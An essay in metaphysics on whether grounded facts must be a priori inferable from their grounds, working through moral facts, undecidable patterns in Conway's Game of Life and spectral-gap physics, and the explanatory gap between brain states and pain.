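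The natural facts need careful wording, because "betrayed" is a criticism of Tom as well as a description, and even "promise" may have some moral content if promising means putting oneself under an obligation. It is safer to give the reasoner what Tom said, what he and Ruth each expected, and what happened next. These are facts about minds and social habits, not about particles. Hunt (2020) complains in *Unscrutable Morality* that Chalmers blurs this difference when he moves from asking whether moral truths follow from PQTI to whether they follow from non-moral truths in general. The complaint matters for deriving morality from physics, but it matters less here because the step in doubt is from the facts about Tom and Ruth to the wrongness of Tom's act.

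### The open question argument

In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that no string of natural terms means the same as a moral term. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", for example, the sentence "we desire to desire this, but it isn't good" would contradict itself, and it doesn't. It remains an open question whether what we desire to desire is good, and Moore thought that every definition in natural terms would leave a similar question open. It would be callous to say that Tom broke his word out of laziness but did nothing wrong, yet that doesn't sound like a contradiction either.

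This argument is about definitions, which the inferability requirement doesn't need, as the case of Smith and the Ford showed. *Normative Principles are Synthetic A Priori* (2021) similarly argues that Moore's argument, suitably modified, shows that moral judgements have no reductive analysis, but that it takes a further argument to show that understanding a moral principle is not enough to justify believing it.

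Yetter-Chappell and Chappell offer a better test with a character called Moral-Mary, who knows all the natural facts, has all the moral concepts and never makes a mistake in logic. Suppose Tom had spent the morning on something that did slightly more good than driving Ruth. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may say that he did the right thing. Deontologists, who think we must fulfil some duties even when breaking them would do more good, may say that he still wronged her. Both theories seem coherent, and Moral-Mary can't tell from her concepts which is true. An egoist, who thinks that people should do only what benefits themselves, might even defend what Tom did in the original case. Egoism is repellent, but egoists aren't obviously misusing the word "ought".

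Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons argue against the view that "right" works like "water", on which the reasoner would only need to be told which property the word stands for. They imagine a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose our use of "right" is guided by whether acts promote happiness, while its use on that planet is guided by whether acts obey certain rules. If "right" worked like "water", the two communities would be talking about different properties, and both could be correct. But they seem to be disagreeing about the same thing, which supports Chalmers's suggestion that basic moral terms are super-rigid. If they are, restricting the requirement to super-rigid sentences does not exclude the moral case.

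### Four responses

If there is no conceptual link between the natural facts and the wrongness, one can conclude that grounding doesn't need such a link. Rosen describes a view of this kind, on which every right act is right because it produces more happiness than any alternative, even though someone could know everything about the nature of rightness without knowing anything about happiness. On this view, the connection between happiness and rightness is another of his Moorean connections.

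A second response is that the natural facts are only part of the ground. *How Principles Ground* (2019) gives the example of someone who ought to send off a paper by a deadline. The ground of this duty seems to include both the fact that they promised to send it and the principle that one ought to keep one's promises. The duty follows from these by simple logic. But Selim Berker has raised the difficulty that such principles seem to contain claims about grounding, for instance that a promise makes it the case that one ought to do what one promised. If the promise does this by itself, it is unclear what the principle adds. *How Principles Ground* replies by distinguishing normative from metaphysical grounding. One could then say that the promise normatively grounds the duty by itself but metaphysically grounds it only together with the principle, and apply the inferability requirement only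 to metaphysical grounding.

The third response is to deny that there are any moral facts, so the natural facts would have none to ground. The fourth is to insist that moral terms can be analysed. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, for example, think that a moral term picks out whatever property plays a certain role, and that we have to discover which one does. Yetter-Chappell and Chappell object that we can ask Moore's question again about the role. A defender can answer, as before, that a correct analysis need not feel obvious.

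Chalmers leaves all four responses open, but he leans toward either denying that there are moral facts or including basic moral principles in the ground. In his version of the second view, nothing natural grounds the principles, but they hold in every possible world, like the basic truths of mathematics. Chalmers allows that someone who rejects both of these views, and also rejects the analysis of moral terms, may have to accept grounding without a conceptual link.

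His preferred form of moral realism preserves the Conceptual/Metaphysical thesis but accepts some facts about right and wrong as fundamental. It also needs further development. Elliott (2014) argues in *Can Moral Principles Explain Supervenience?* that principles can't explain why moral properties depend on natural ones until we have an account of what the principles are and how they relate to the properties.

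### A priori without being conceptual

These four responses are for people who think grounding needs a *conceptual* link. The inferability requirement is weaker, since the inference only has to be a priori. Perhaps we can know by reflection that it is wrong to let people down out of laziness, without this being part of what "wrong" means. The reasoner could then infer from the natural facts alone that Tom acted wrongly. Those facts could fully ground the wrongness of his act, and the requirement would still be true.

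Yetter-Chappell and Chappell distinguish two ways of being ideally rational. A *procedurally* rational thinker reasons flawlessly from whatever starting points they have. A *substantively* rational thinker also has the correct rational intuitions, and so can work out every a priori truth, including those that don't follow from concepts. Moral-Mary can't choose between consequentialism and deontology if she is only procedurally rational, but she can if she is substantively rational and the basic moral truths are a priori.

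People seem to learn moral principles by thinking about imaginary cases, but nobody has ever found out by reflection which nerve firings go with pain. This is a reason to give the reasoner moral insight without also giving it the insight that certain nerve firings hurt. Without such a difference, it may look like cheating to supply whatever insight the inference needs. The comparison assumes that moral knowledge doesn't rest on experience, and some philosophers doubt this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* considers whether moral perception or emotion could justify moral judgements instead.

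If we learn moral truths through our emotions, Chalmers says, the ideal reasoner will need "a big heart as well as a big brain". Hunt replies that nobody could have all the feelings needed to learn every moral truth, because some emotions, such as malice and compassion, exclude each other. Even if that is so, inferability doesn't require one reasoner to know everything at once. It would be threatened only if the feelings needed to recognise one particular wrong excluded each other, or if feelings served as evidence from experience and not just as a way of appreciating what the natural facts already settle.

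Ideal reasoners might also agree on all the natural facts and still disagree about Tom. In a draft quoted in *Getting Moral Truths from Non-Moral Truths* (2010), Chalmers says it would then be natural to conclude that neither side is correct. He finds it unattractive to posit moral truths that ideal reasoners couldn't know by reflection, because our best reason to believe in moral truths is that we seem to know some. This is a persuasive reason to doubt that such truths exist, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. A single one with a full natural ground would refute the requirement.

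### Why some reductions leave gaps

Mehta, in *Phenomenal, normative, and other explanatory gaps*, gives a single explanation of the gaps about morality and experience. He treats a reduction as a claim about essence, so that water reduces to H2O if to be water is to be H2O. He thinks an ordinary reduction begins with a conceptual truth that identifies what to look for. For example, if a single kind of stuff is clear and odourless, fills the lakes and so on, then to be water is to be that kind of stuff. Information about the world, stated without the concept of water or its close relatives, then shows that H2O is that stuff.

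The search can fail without leaving a gap. From the concept of a quark, we may know to look for whatever plays a certain role in physics, and we may then find that quarks play it and reduce to nothing simpler. A gap arises when we have no conceptual truth to start the search. Perhaps it is a conceptual truth that something is good for a person if and only if, and because, they have a certain kind of reason to desire it. But "reason" is itself a moral or evaluative concept, so we can't work out from this truth what to look for among the natural facts. Similarly, we may be able to explain an experience of orange in terms of experiences of red and yellow, but not in terms of anything outside experience.

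Mehta allows that it may be a conceptual truth that killing a person purely for sport is wrong. He points out that this truth gives a condition under which an act is wrong, but not an account of what wrongness is, so the gap remains. But the inferability requirement needs only such a condition. A reasoner who knew that someone had killed a person purely for sport could infer that they had acted wrongly, even if nobody could say what wrongness is in natural terms. If a similar truth covers laziness and broken promises, Tom's case is no counterexample even to the Conceptual/Metaphysical thesis. Cases on which consequentialists and deontologists disagree would still be a problem.

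Mehta attributes the missing conceptual truths to *basic* concepts, which refer to things directly rather than through other concepts. He suggests that evolution gave us separate systems for perceiving, guiding our choices and reading other minds, and that each passes information to the rest of our thinking through a few basic concepts. Opponents of reduction can accept all this, but they must add that basic concepts of this kind always refer to fundamental things. Mehta objects that this addition does nothing to explain the gaps and increases the number of fundamental things.

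To show that a basic concept can refer to something that isn't fundamental, he imagines a creature with built-in detectors for hydrogen, oxygen and chemical bonds. Whenever they register H2O, the creature applies its concept of water. That concept is basic, although water isn't fundamental. The example also counts against the inferability requirement. If the creature later read about H2O in a chemistry book, it couldn't infer from its concept of water that this was the stuff it had been detecting. Yet molecules would make its lakes full of water, just as they do ours.

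A defender could reply that the creature has one fact under two descriptions, or that an ideal reasoner would use better concepts. Mehta answers a similar appeal to ideal concepts. If we define an ideal set of concepts as one whose basic concepts refer only to fundamental things, then its basic concepts trivially do so. We would still have to find out whether the set included basic concepts of pain and wrongness, and we can't learn that from the gaps in our own thinking.

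Mehta thinks we can test reductions without relying on gaps. For example, the experience of red is more like the experience of orange than that of yellow, so we can look for brain states with matching relations. Such a match is good evidence that the experiences and brain states are connected. But a dualist who thinks laws of nature link brains to experiences would expect the same match, so we have to choose between reduction and dualism by their simplicity.

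### Whether the gaps stand or fall together

The moral gap may seem to help physicalists. If the natural facts make Tom's act wrong despite a gap, then the gap about pain is only weak evidence that pain has no physical ground. But one can also reason in the other direction and conclude that the natural facts are not enough to ground either wrongness or pain. Chalmers comes close to this view, since he thinks that facts about experience are fundamental and that basic moral principles are too, if there are any moral facts. Even if the two gaps have the same psychological cause, that wouldn't show which conclusion is right.

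Much depends on how sure we are, before thinking about gaps, that the natural facts are the *full* ground. In everyday explanations, we leave out what everyone takes for granted. We say that a match lit because someone struck it, and don't mention the oxygen. "Because he promised" is a good answer to why Tom should have got up, but it may leave out a moral principle in the same way, so it is weak evidence that the natural facts ground the wrongness by themselves.

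Yetter-Chappell and Chappell argue that a fully rational thinker could not conceive of a world with all our natural facts and none of our moral ones, but they think such a thinker could conceive of a world with all our physical facts and no experience. If they are right, the moral case shows at most that natural facts can fully ground moral facts without a conceptual link. If nobody could infer pain from physics, physicalists need an example of full grounding without an *a priori* link, and the moral case doesn't provide one.

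Moral facts are also much easier to doubt than experience. Someone might think that nothing is really right or wrong, and that when we condemn Tom we only express disapproval. It would be much harder to persuade Ruth, who is still waiting for her operation, that nothing hurts.

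## A pattern in the Game of Life

It is hard to say exactly which natural facts make Tom's act wrong, or whether they do so by themselves. In the Game of Life, however, we can write down every lower-level truth. The game, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, has no players. It is an infinite grid of square cells, each either alive or dead, that all change together in steps according to a single rule. As Bedau (1997) states it in *Weak Emergence*, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were.

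Suppose the only living cells are three in a horizontal row. The middle cell has two living neighbours, so it survives. Each end cell has only one, so both die. The dead cells directly above and below the middle cell each touch all three living cells, so they come alive, and no other dead cell touches more than two. The next step therefore has a vertical row of three. By the same reasoning, the step after that brings back the horizontal row. This pattern, called a *blinker*, alternates between the two rows for ever.

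A *glider* has five living cells. Here it is over four steps, with # for a living cell:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

At step 0, the living cell in the top row has only one living neighbour, so it is dead at step 1. The first cell of the second row is dead but has three living neighbours, so it comes alive. By step 4, the original shape reappears one cell further down and one further to the right. Nothing has moved, since cells only switch between alive and dead. Only one of the five cells alive at the start is alive at step 4.

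### Seeing the glider

Suppose a reasoner knows the state of every cell at one step. To work out whether there is a glider in a certain place, it also needs the concept of a glider. On the simplest version of that concept, a glider is five living cells in one of the shapes above, or a rotation of one, surrounded by dead cells. That makes sixteen arrangements, four for each of the four diagonal directions. The reasoner can compare the cells with these arrangements, and needs no experience to know that if the cells are like *this*, there is a glider here. A reasoner without the concept would know just as much about each cell, but wouldn't group the five living cells together.

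This inference is easier than the one from particles to water, because "glider" has a short and complete definition in terms of cells. It also avoids Schaffer's problem about molecules. Someone who thinks that only the cells exist can still agree that there is a glider here, if that means only that five cells are arranged in a certain way.

The concept of a glider could include more than a shape. Brodu's *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems* describes Russ Abbott's distinction between *static* emergence, where the definition of the higher-level feature doesn't involve time, and *dynamic* emergence, where it does. The hardness of diamond is static, and so is a glider if it only has to have the right shape. But if a glider must also travel, the shape isn't enough, because the five cells may be about to run into something. The reasoner then needs the rule and the states of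 the surrounding cells, and has to work out the next few steps.

Identifying the present pattern from the present cells is therefore a different task from predicting a later pattern from the first state and the rule. People often confuse the two when they say that a higher-level fact can't be derived from lower-level ones. The fact that there is a glider at step 4 holds in virtue of the cells at step 4. A reasoner who knows those cells can identify the glider at once, while one who knows only the rule and the cells at step 0 must first apply the rule four times.

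### Deriving by simulation

Even small patterns can require considerable work. The *R pentomino* also has only five living cells, but it grows irregularly, producing gliders along the way. Bedau reports that it stabilizes after 1,103 steps, within a region of 51 by 109 cells. When he wrote, the only known way to find this out was to apply the rule repeatedly and watch.

Bedau calls a large-scale state of a system *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the system's rule and external conditions, "but only by simulation". In Life, the only external condition is the first state, and simulating means applying the rule one step at a time. Not everything in Life is weakly emergent, since one can tell with a little reflection that a grid with only living cells on one side and only dead cells on the other won't soon produce a glider. For most starting patterns there is no such shortcut. Bedau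 thinks this isn't due to human limitations, since even a calculator like Laplace's intellect "would still need to simulate".

Weak emergence is compatible with the inferability requirement, because whatever is weakly emergent can, by definition, be derived from the first state and the rule. People usually learn the result by running the simulation on a computer, so their knowledge rests partly on experience, as it does when they trust a pocket calculator. But an ideal reasoner could apply the rule 1,103 times in its head, and the length of the calculation would not make it any less a priori.

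*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's objection that weak emergence, being defined by what one can derive, concerns only our knowledge and not the world itself. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, doubts that simulation is unavoidable in the cases that matter. He illustrates shortcuts with bacteria that divide once in each generation. To count them after n generations, one could add each new bacterium separately, double the total n times, or use the formula 2ⁿ. He also cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on *cellular automata*, the family of rule-governed grids to which Life belongs. They showed that merging neighbouring cells into larger ones can turn an automaton that seems to have no shortcut into one that is easy to predict, though detail is lost. So a reasoner may have to simulate to predict every cell but not to predict the broad pattern.

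### Patterns that never die out

Simulation can show what a pattern is like at any given step. But the claim that a pattern never dies out is about every step, and no amount of simulation covers them all. A short proof establishes the claim for the blinker, since each of its two states leads to the other, but no method settles the question for every pattern.

The reason is that one can build a computer inside Life. Some patterns, called glider guns, emit gliders at regular intervals, and others, called eaters, destroy any glider that hits them. Conway proved that one can combine these into logic gates, and the gates into a universal computer, which can run any program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. If there were such an algorithm, we could write a program that takes the text of any program, uses the algorithm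 to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it didn't, which is impossible.

Bedau concludes that no algorithm can tell, for every pattern in Life, whether it will ever stabilise. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) likewise calls it undecidable whether a cellular automaton will end up with no living cells. Faster computers would not help. A problem is undecidable only if no algorithm can solve it, however inefficient, as *Undecidability in Physics* (Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues, 2024) emphasises.

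Tabatabaei Ghomi points out that undecidability rules out only a single method that works for all cases, and that different methods may still work for very many of them. If a pattern does die out, anyone who simulates it for long enough will see this happen. The difficulty is only in confirming that a pattern will never die out.

To apply the inferability requirement, we need a particular fact rather than a whole class of questions. A further argument, which Gu and colleagues credit to Gregory Chaitin, supplies one. If a fixed list of true mathematical axioms could prove, for every pattern that never dies out, that it never does, we could determine whether any pattern dies out by simulating it while checking every possible proof in order of length. Eventually, either the pattern would die out or we would find a proof that it never does. But no algorithm can decide this for every pattern,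 so for any such list there is at least one pattern that never dies out although the axioms can't prove it. We will call one of these patterns U.

### What grounds U's survival

U's survival is plausibly a grounded fact, but there are two candidates for its ground. One is the first state together with the rule, which we could write on a sheet of paper. The other is the infinite history, which gives the state of every cell at step 0, step 1 and so on.

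The history is the more obvious choice. The instances plausibly ground the generalisation, as in the case of the department whose members all like disco. Here the instances are that some cell is alive at step 0, that some cell is alive at step 1, and so on.

Life can be treated as a piece of mathematics, in which nothing causes anything and each state follows from the one before as 8 follows from doubling 4. It is natural to say that the first state and the rule ground each later state, and that these states ground U's survival. By Rosen's principles, the sheet of paper would then describe a ground of U's survival. It also seems to be a full ground, because nothing else goes into producing the history. If the grid were a physical machine, there would be a good objection that earlier states cause later ones and so don't ground them.

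### Three strengths of reasoner

Whether U's survival can be inferred depends on how far we idealise the reasoner. A *polynomially bounded* reasoner can take only a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, for example with its square or cube. We call what it can infer *efficiently inferable*. A *finite but unbounded* reasoner follows fixed rules of proof and can take any finite number of steps. An *infinite* reasoner can take in infinitely many premises and complete infinitely many steps, for example by doing the first step in half a minute, the second in a quarter of a minute, and so on, so that it finishes them all in one minute.

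The polynomially bounded reasoner can infer gliders from cells, since each cell adds only a fixed amount of checking. It can also predict how a pattern will develop, if the number of steps to be predicted counts as part of the size of the problem. After t steps, a pattern that began w cells wide still fits into a square w + 2t cells wide, so simulating it takes roughly t(w + 2t)² checks. But we can ask in one line whether a certain cell will be alive after 10³⁰ steps, while the simulation takes 10³⁰ steps, and each further digit in the number makes it at least ten times longer. Because Life can simulate any computer, the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in complexity theory, rules out any method that always answers such questions in a number of steps polynomial in their length.

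The finite but unbounded reasoner can answer all of these questions. It could also deal with any finite version of Life. For example, a board of 20 by 20 cells whose opposite edges join up has only 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10¹²⁰, so it must repeat a state within that many steps and then keep repeating the same cycle. No real computer could run that many steps, but the reasoner could, and would then know whether the pattern ever dies out.

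On the infinite grid, this reasoner can't infer U's survival from the first state and the rule if its axioms are the ones we used to choose U. If we added U's survival as an axiom, the same problem would arise for another pattern. The infinite history doesn't help either, because a finite proof can use only finitely many premises. The fact that U is alive at the first billion steps, for example, leaves open whether it is alive at the next. This is true even of the blinker if the reasoner knows only its history, although a finite reasoner can infer the blinker's survival from its first state and the rule.

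The infinite reasoner can use either base. Given the history, it reads the whole list and finds a living cell at every step. Given the first state and the rule, it works out the history and then does the same. It relies on what logicians call the *omega rule*, which allows one to infer that every number has a property from the infinitely many premises that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on. This inference is no more doubtful than inferring that all three members of the department like disco from a premise about each member, and differs only in length.

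### Undecidable matter

The same thing happens in models of physics. Gu and colleagues use the *Ising lattice*, a simple model of a magnet in which each point of a grid has a *spin* of 0 or 1 and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. They design the interactions so that, in the lattice's lowest-energy state, each layer of spins is the next step of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field along one edge fixes the first state. The automaton's whole history is then laid out in space at a single time, so nobody can object that the earlier steps merely cause the later ones.

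The average magnetisation of such a lattice depends on how many of the automaton's cells are alive over its entire history, and Gu and colleagues prove that this is undecidable. They conclude that one can't in general derive the large-scale properties of these lattices from a microscopic description. But they use "microscopic description" to mean the interactions within one repeating block and the field along the lattice's edge, and this corresponds to the sheet of paper. An infinite reasoner could work out the average from a description that gave the state of every spin.

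In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf prove a similar result about the *spectral gap* of a quantum system, which is the difference between the lowest energy the system can have and the next lowest. The gap determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures, and phase transitions occur where it vanishes. They consider a square lattice of L by L quantum particles in which every particle interacts with its neighbours in the same way, so three finite tables of numbers describe all the interactions. They call the system *gapped* if, for all sufficiently large L, it has a single lowest-energy state and the gap never falls below some fixed positive amount. It is *gapless* if the possible energies just above the lowest one form a continuous range as L goes to infinity.

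Their proof constructs a separate system for each input to a universal computer. The system's lowest-energy state encodes the computer's entire run on that input. A set of tiles that can cover the plane only in a non-repeating pattern forces squares of ever larger sizes to appear all over the lattice, with a copy of the run along one edge of each. Every copy that stops adds a little energy. If the computer stops on the input, the number of squares large enough for the run to finish grows with the area of the lattice, so the added energy grows without limit and the system has a gap of at least 1. If the computer never stops, the system is gapless. An algorithm that could distinguish gapped systems from gapless ones could therefore also determine which inputs make the computer stop.

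The result depends on letting the lattice grow without end. For any particular size L, a finite calculation gives the gap. But a lattice may look gapless at every size anyone has tried and then acquire a gap at some larger size, and no algorithm can calculate that size in general. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues explain that an undecidable problem must contain a hidden infinity, because one can solve any finite problem by checking every possible solution. They add that undecidability belongs to the mathematical model and not to the physical system, since a laboratory can't hold infinitely many particles. Gu and colleagues reply to a similar worry that physicists need infinite models to understand real materials, since concepts such as a phase transition strictly apply only to infinite systems. This explains why the models are useful, but it doesn't show that any real magnet has a property that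 a finite reasoner couldn't work out.

In 2020 Johannes Bausch and others proved that the spectral gap is undecidable even for a one-dimensional chain of particles. But Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, show that an arbitrarily small change to the interactions removes the undecidability from that construction. The chain divides itself into segments, each running a copy of the computation. Each boundary between segments adds energy, which the construction balances against a reduction that shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer. Each segment therefore adds a tiny amount of energy overall unless the program stops there, in which case the total drops. If every boundary adds slightly more energy, the boundary energy exceeds the reduction in all segments above a certain length, which one can calculate. Programs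 that need a longer segment to stop then no longer affect the gap, so it is enough to check finitely many chain lengths. Nobody knows whether the two-dimensional result is fragile too.

In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) define the gap for the infinite system itself, as the least energy that any local disturbance adds, and show that it is undecidable even in one dimension. The undecidability therefore doesn't come from approximating an infinite system by finite ones, whose gap can depend on what happens at their edges. They give an algorithm that produces ever better upper bounds on the gap, and prove that no algorithm can do the same with lower bounds. They also show that if a given simple state doesn't have the lowest energy, a finite computation will always reveal this, but if it does, no general method can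 confirm it. Similarly, if a pattern in the Game of Life dies out, running it for long enough will show this, but if it survives for ever, no general method can confirm it.

### How much idealisation the requirement needs

If the first state and the rule fully ground what happens later, the inferability requirement is false for polynomially bounded reasoners, because they can't efficiently infer some of the later facts. One could avoid this by insisting that only the cells at a given step ground the pattern at that step, since a polynomially bounded reasoner can read the pattern from those cells quickly. But the requirement would still be false for finite but unbounded reasoners, because on either view U's survival has a full ground from which they can't infer it. They can meet the requirement only if we limit it to finite systems over finite times, or to other facts with finite proofs.

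The version of the requirement that survives in full generality allows the reasoner to be infinite. The requirement was never about what anyone could actually work out, so this is a less desperate measure than it may seem. Chalmers and Jackson already let their reasoner start from the conjunction of all microphysical truths, and there may be infinitely many of those if the universe is infinite. Someone who thinks that a proof must be finite to give knowledge will reject this version. They could then say, as Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) do in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, that a fact can have an adequate explanation that no finite mechanical procedure could derive. However, that paper also relies on the much-disputed claim that human understanding can go beyond any algorithm.

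Allowing an infinite reasoner makes the requirement easier to defend but harder to use against physicalism. An opponent of physicalism can no longer just point out that nobody can derive an experience from physics, or that no computer ever could. They have to show that the inference would still fail after infinitely many steps. The example of U doesn't show this, because a finite reasoner fails there only for lack of steps.

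## Pain and the brain

Suppose Nadia burns her finger on a hot kettle. The heat damages her skin, nerves carry signals to her brain, cells there begin to fire, and she snatches her hand away. An ideal reasoner who knew what every particle was doing could infer all of this. It is much less clear that the reasoner could infer that her finger hurts. Working through more steps helps in the Game of Life, but it is hard to see how it would help here.

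Philosophers usually call the brain activity that goes with pain "C-fibre firing". Schaffer (2020), in *Naturalistic Dualism and the Problem of the Physical Correlate*, points out that real C-fibres lie outside the brain and send the spinal cord signals about possible injuries, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. The name is a placeholder for whatever pattern of activity neuroscientists eventually find.

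### The argument

If grounded facts are always inferable from their grounds, there is a short argument against physicalism:

1. If the physical facts fully ground the fact that Nadia is in pain, then the physical truths entail a priori that she is in pain.
2. The physical truths do not entail a priori that she is in pain.
3. So the physical facts do not fully ground her pain.
4. If physicalism is true, the physical facts fully ground her pain.
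5. So physicalism is false.

The reasoner is also allowed to know its own place and time, and that there is nothing else in the world. It is not allowed to start with truths about experience, because one of them is that Nadia is in pain.

Step 1 applies the inferability requirement to pain. The best-known support for step 2 is a story Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she finally sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she could have inferred this from the physical facts, she would have known it already. One can tell the same story about a neuroscientist born unable to feel pain. Goff (2019), in *Grounding, Analysis, and Russellian Monism*, says that few philosophers now dispute that the argument reveals a gap in our knowledge. They disagree about whether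 it also shows that experience is something over and above the physical facts.

The other support comes from *zombies*, imaginary creatures physically exactly like us but without experience. Nadia's zombie twin snatches her hand away, swears and holds her finger under the cold tap, but she feels no pain. This description doesn't seem contradictory. If even an ideal reasoner would find no contradiction in it, then the physical truths do not entail a priori that Nadia is in pain. Opponents of physicalism usually go on to argue that zombies are possible because they are conceivable, but the inference from conceivability to possibility is controversial. The argument above relies on the inferability requirement instead.

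Dualists accept the whole argument. Ground physicalists reject step 1, and a priori physicalists reject step 2. A posteriori physicalists accept step 2, and those who identify pain with a brain state can reject step 4, since nothing grounds itself. But facts about particles presumably ground the brain state, and therefore the pain. So these physicalists must add that the reasoner can infer the fact that Nadia is in pain when we state it in neural terms, but not when we state the same fact as "Nadia is in pain".

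### Whether better reasoning would be enough

David Lewis and David Armstrong developed a version of a priori physicalism on which the concept of pain is the concept of a state with a certain role. Roughly, injuries cause the state, and it makes people wince, nurse the injured part and want the pain to stop. The reasoner can work out from the physical truths which state plays this role in Nadia, and so can infer that she is in pain. Her zombie twin has a state with the same role, so the twin is in pain too. On this view, zombies seem conceivable only because we haven't thought the description through, just as someone might think they can conceive of a largest prime number.

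Lewis also argued that when Mary sees the tomato, she gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red, much as someone does when they learn to ride a bicycle. On his view, she doesn't discover a further fact, so her ignorance in the room is no evidence that a fact was missing from her books.

Peter Carruthers, in *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’*, allows that our ordinary concept of pain may include its causes and effects. But he thinks we can separate out the part we use when we recognise a pain simply by how it feels. This leaves a *purely recognitional* concept, which we might express as "this feel", and which has no a priori connection with injuries or wincing. Someone with this concept could know that some state in Nadia plays the role of pain and still wonder whether it has this feel. Ludwig Wittgenstein and Jerry Fodor both argued against purely recognitional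 concepts. A priori physicalists probably have to do the same, or else argue that such concepts contain more than we notice when we use them.

A priori physicalists can also point out that nobody yet knows the whole of physics. Newton's laws settled questions that people once thought the facts about mass left open. But we can show Euclid's proof to someone who thinks there might be a largest prime, whereas nobody has produced a comparable proof that Nadia's twin must be in pain, except by starting from a definition of pain that opponents reject. A priori physicalism would let us keep the inferability requirement without restricting it, but its defenders have not yet shown that pain can be inferred from facts about the brain.

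### One state, two ways of thinking

A posteriori physicalists agree that zombies are conceivable. Many of them hold that pain is a brain state and say, as Block and Stalnaker did about water, that an identity needs no explanation. Michael Tye calls the explanatory gap a "cognitive illusion", according to Blaesi's paper on the Blog of the APA. But someone with enough information can work out that Twain is Clemens, while more information about the brain doesn't seem to help anyone work out that pain is a brain state. Physicalists still need to explain this difference, even if the identity itself needs no explanation.

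The usual explanation appeals to *phenomenal concepts*, the concepts we use to think about our own experiences as we have them. If we apply these concepts purely by recognition, we can't work out when they apply from information in other terms, however much of it we have. The gap would then arise even if pain were physical. On this account, Mary learns a new way to think about a fact she already knew.

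Carruthers accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that when physics explains something about the large-scale world, an a priori entailment must be available. He thinks one is usually available because our concepts of large-scale things include the role those things play. Part of our concept of heat, for example, is that hot things damage skin and make plants wilt. When we learn that fast molecules rupture cells and evaporate water, we can see that they do what heat does. Our concept "this feel" includes no such role, so we have no role to check neurons against.

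He also agrees with Chalmers and Jackson that a bare identity between pain and a brain state would explain very little, perhaps only when pains begin and end. We want to know why we can recognise our experiences by introspection, why they have more detail than we can describe, and why they seem private. *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’* suggests that theories on which experiences represent things might explain all of this in physical terms. They could also explain why any creature with recognitional concepts will keep thinking "all that might be true without this feel".

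We still couldn't infer a priori from the theory that Nadia has *this* feel. Carruthers argues that this doesn't matter, by distinguishing two ways of counting facts. Suppose John is thinking of Richard Nixon. We can report this by naming Nixon or by describing him as the president who resigned because of Watergate. The two reports state one *thick* fact, because they are about the same people and properties, but two *thin* facts, because they use different concepts. We can't expect an explanation to cover every thin fact, since there are infinitely many. But it can cover the thick fact about Nadia by describing her pain as the state she is now recognising by introspection. Similarly, astronomers stopped trying to explain why the sun crosses the sky and instead explained why it appears to.

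The comparison with astronomy is imperfect because astronomers gave up the belief that the sun crosses the sky, while Nadia has no reason to give up the belief that her finger has this feel. Carruthers acknowledges the difference, but replies that an explanation is complete when it has answered every question that still needs an answer. His critics will say that it still needs to answer why her finger has this feel.

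His distinction lets a posteriori physicalists keep a version of the inferability requirement. The reasoner could infer every thick fact about pain under some description, and would miss only some of the ways of stating it. Chalmers's restriction to super-rigid expressions is an obstacle to this reply. If "this feel" is super-rigid, what it picks out can't depend on some hidden fact about the actual world, so we can't treat it like "water" or "Twain". The disagreement is therefore about whether a phenomenal concept tells us what pain is or only lets us point to it.

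Howell's survey also discusses the objection that if an ideal reasoner can infer everything about lakes, tigers and chairs from physics, it looks suspicious to make an exception for pain. The objection depends on how well those other inferences work, and even Chalmers and Jackson's inference to truths about water used truths about experience as well as physics. A posteriori physicalists can also grant that the other inferences work and attribute the exception to our concepts of pain, which differ from our concepts of chairs in a way we can describe.

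Chalmers has objected to this strategy with a dilemma about zombies. If we can conceive of zombies that lack the special feature of our phenomenal concepts, then physics doesn't explain that feature, and the strategy has replaced one explanatory gap with another. If zombies must have the feature too, then the feature can't explain what we know about our experiences, since zombies have no experiences to know about. A posteriori physicalists can reply that, if experience is physical, a purely physical account of our concepts does explain our knowledge, although we can't see this a priori. That reply is consistent but unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept physicalism.

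### Blaesi's dilemma

Ground physicalists hold that Nadia's pain is distinct from the state of her brain but grounded in it. The view has several attractions. It allows different physical states to ground pain in people and octopuses. It explains why physically identical people can't differ in their pains, since full grounds necessitate what they ground. It also allows the nature of pain to be just how it feels.

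Blaesi argues that the view still leaves an explanatory gap. The state of Nadia's brain may explain her pain, but something must also explain why that state grounds pain rather than pleasure or nothing at all. If a certain rate of C-fibre firing grounds pain in Nadia, it presumably does so in anyone, and listing the people in whom this pattern holds doesn't explain it. The nature of C-fibre firing doesn't explain it either, because a neuroscientist who had never felt pain could know everything about what it is for a C-fibre to fire. The nature of grounding doesn't help, because a colour-blind philosopher can understand grounding without knowing what grounds the colours of things. One could posit a basic metaphysical law, but Blaesi thinks it would be as unexplained as the laws dualists posit.

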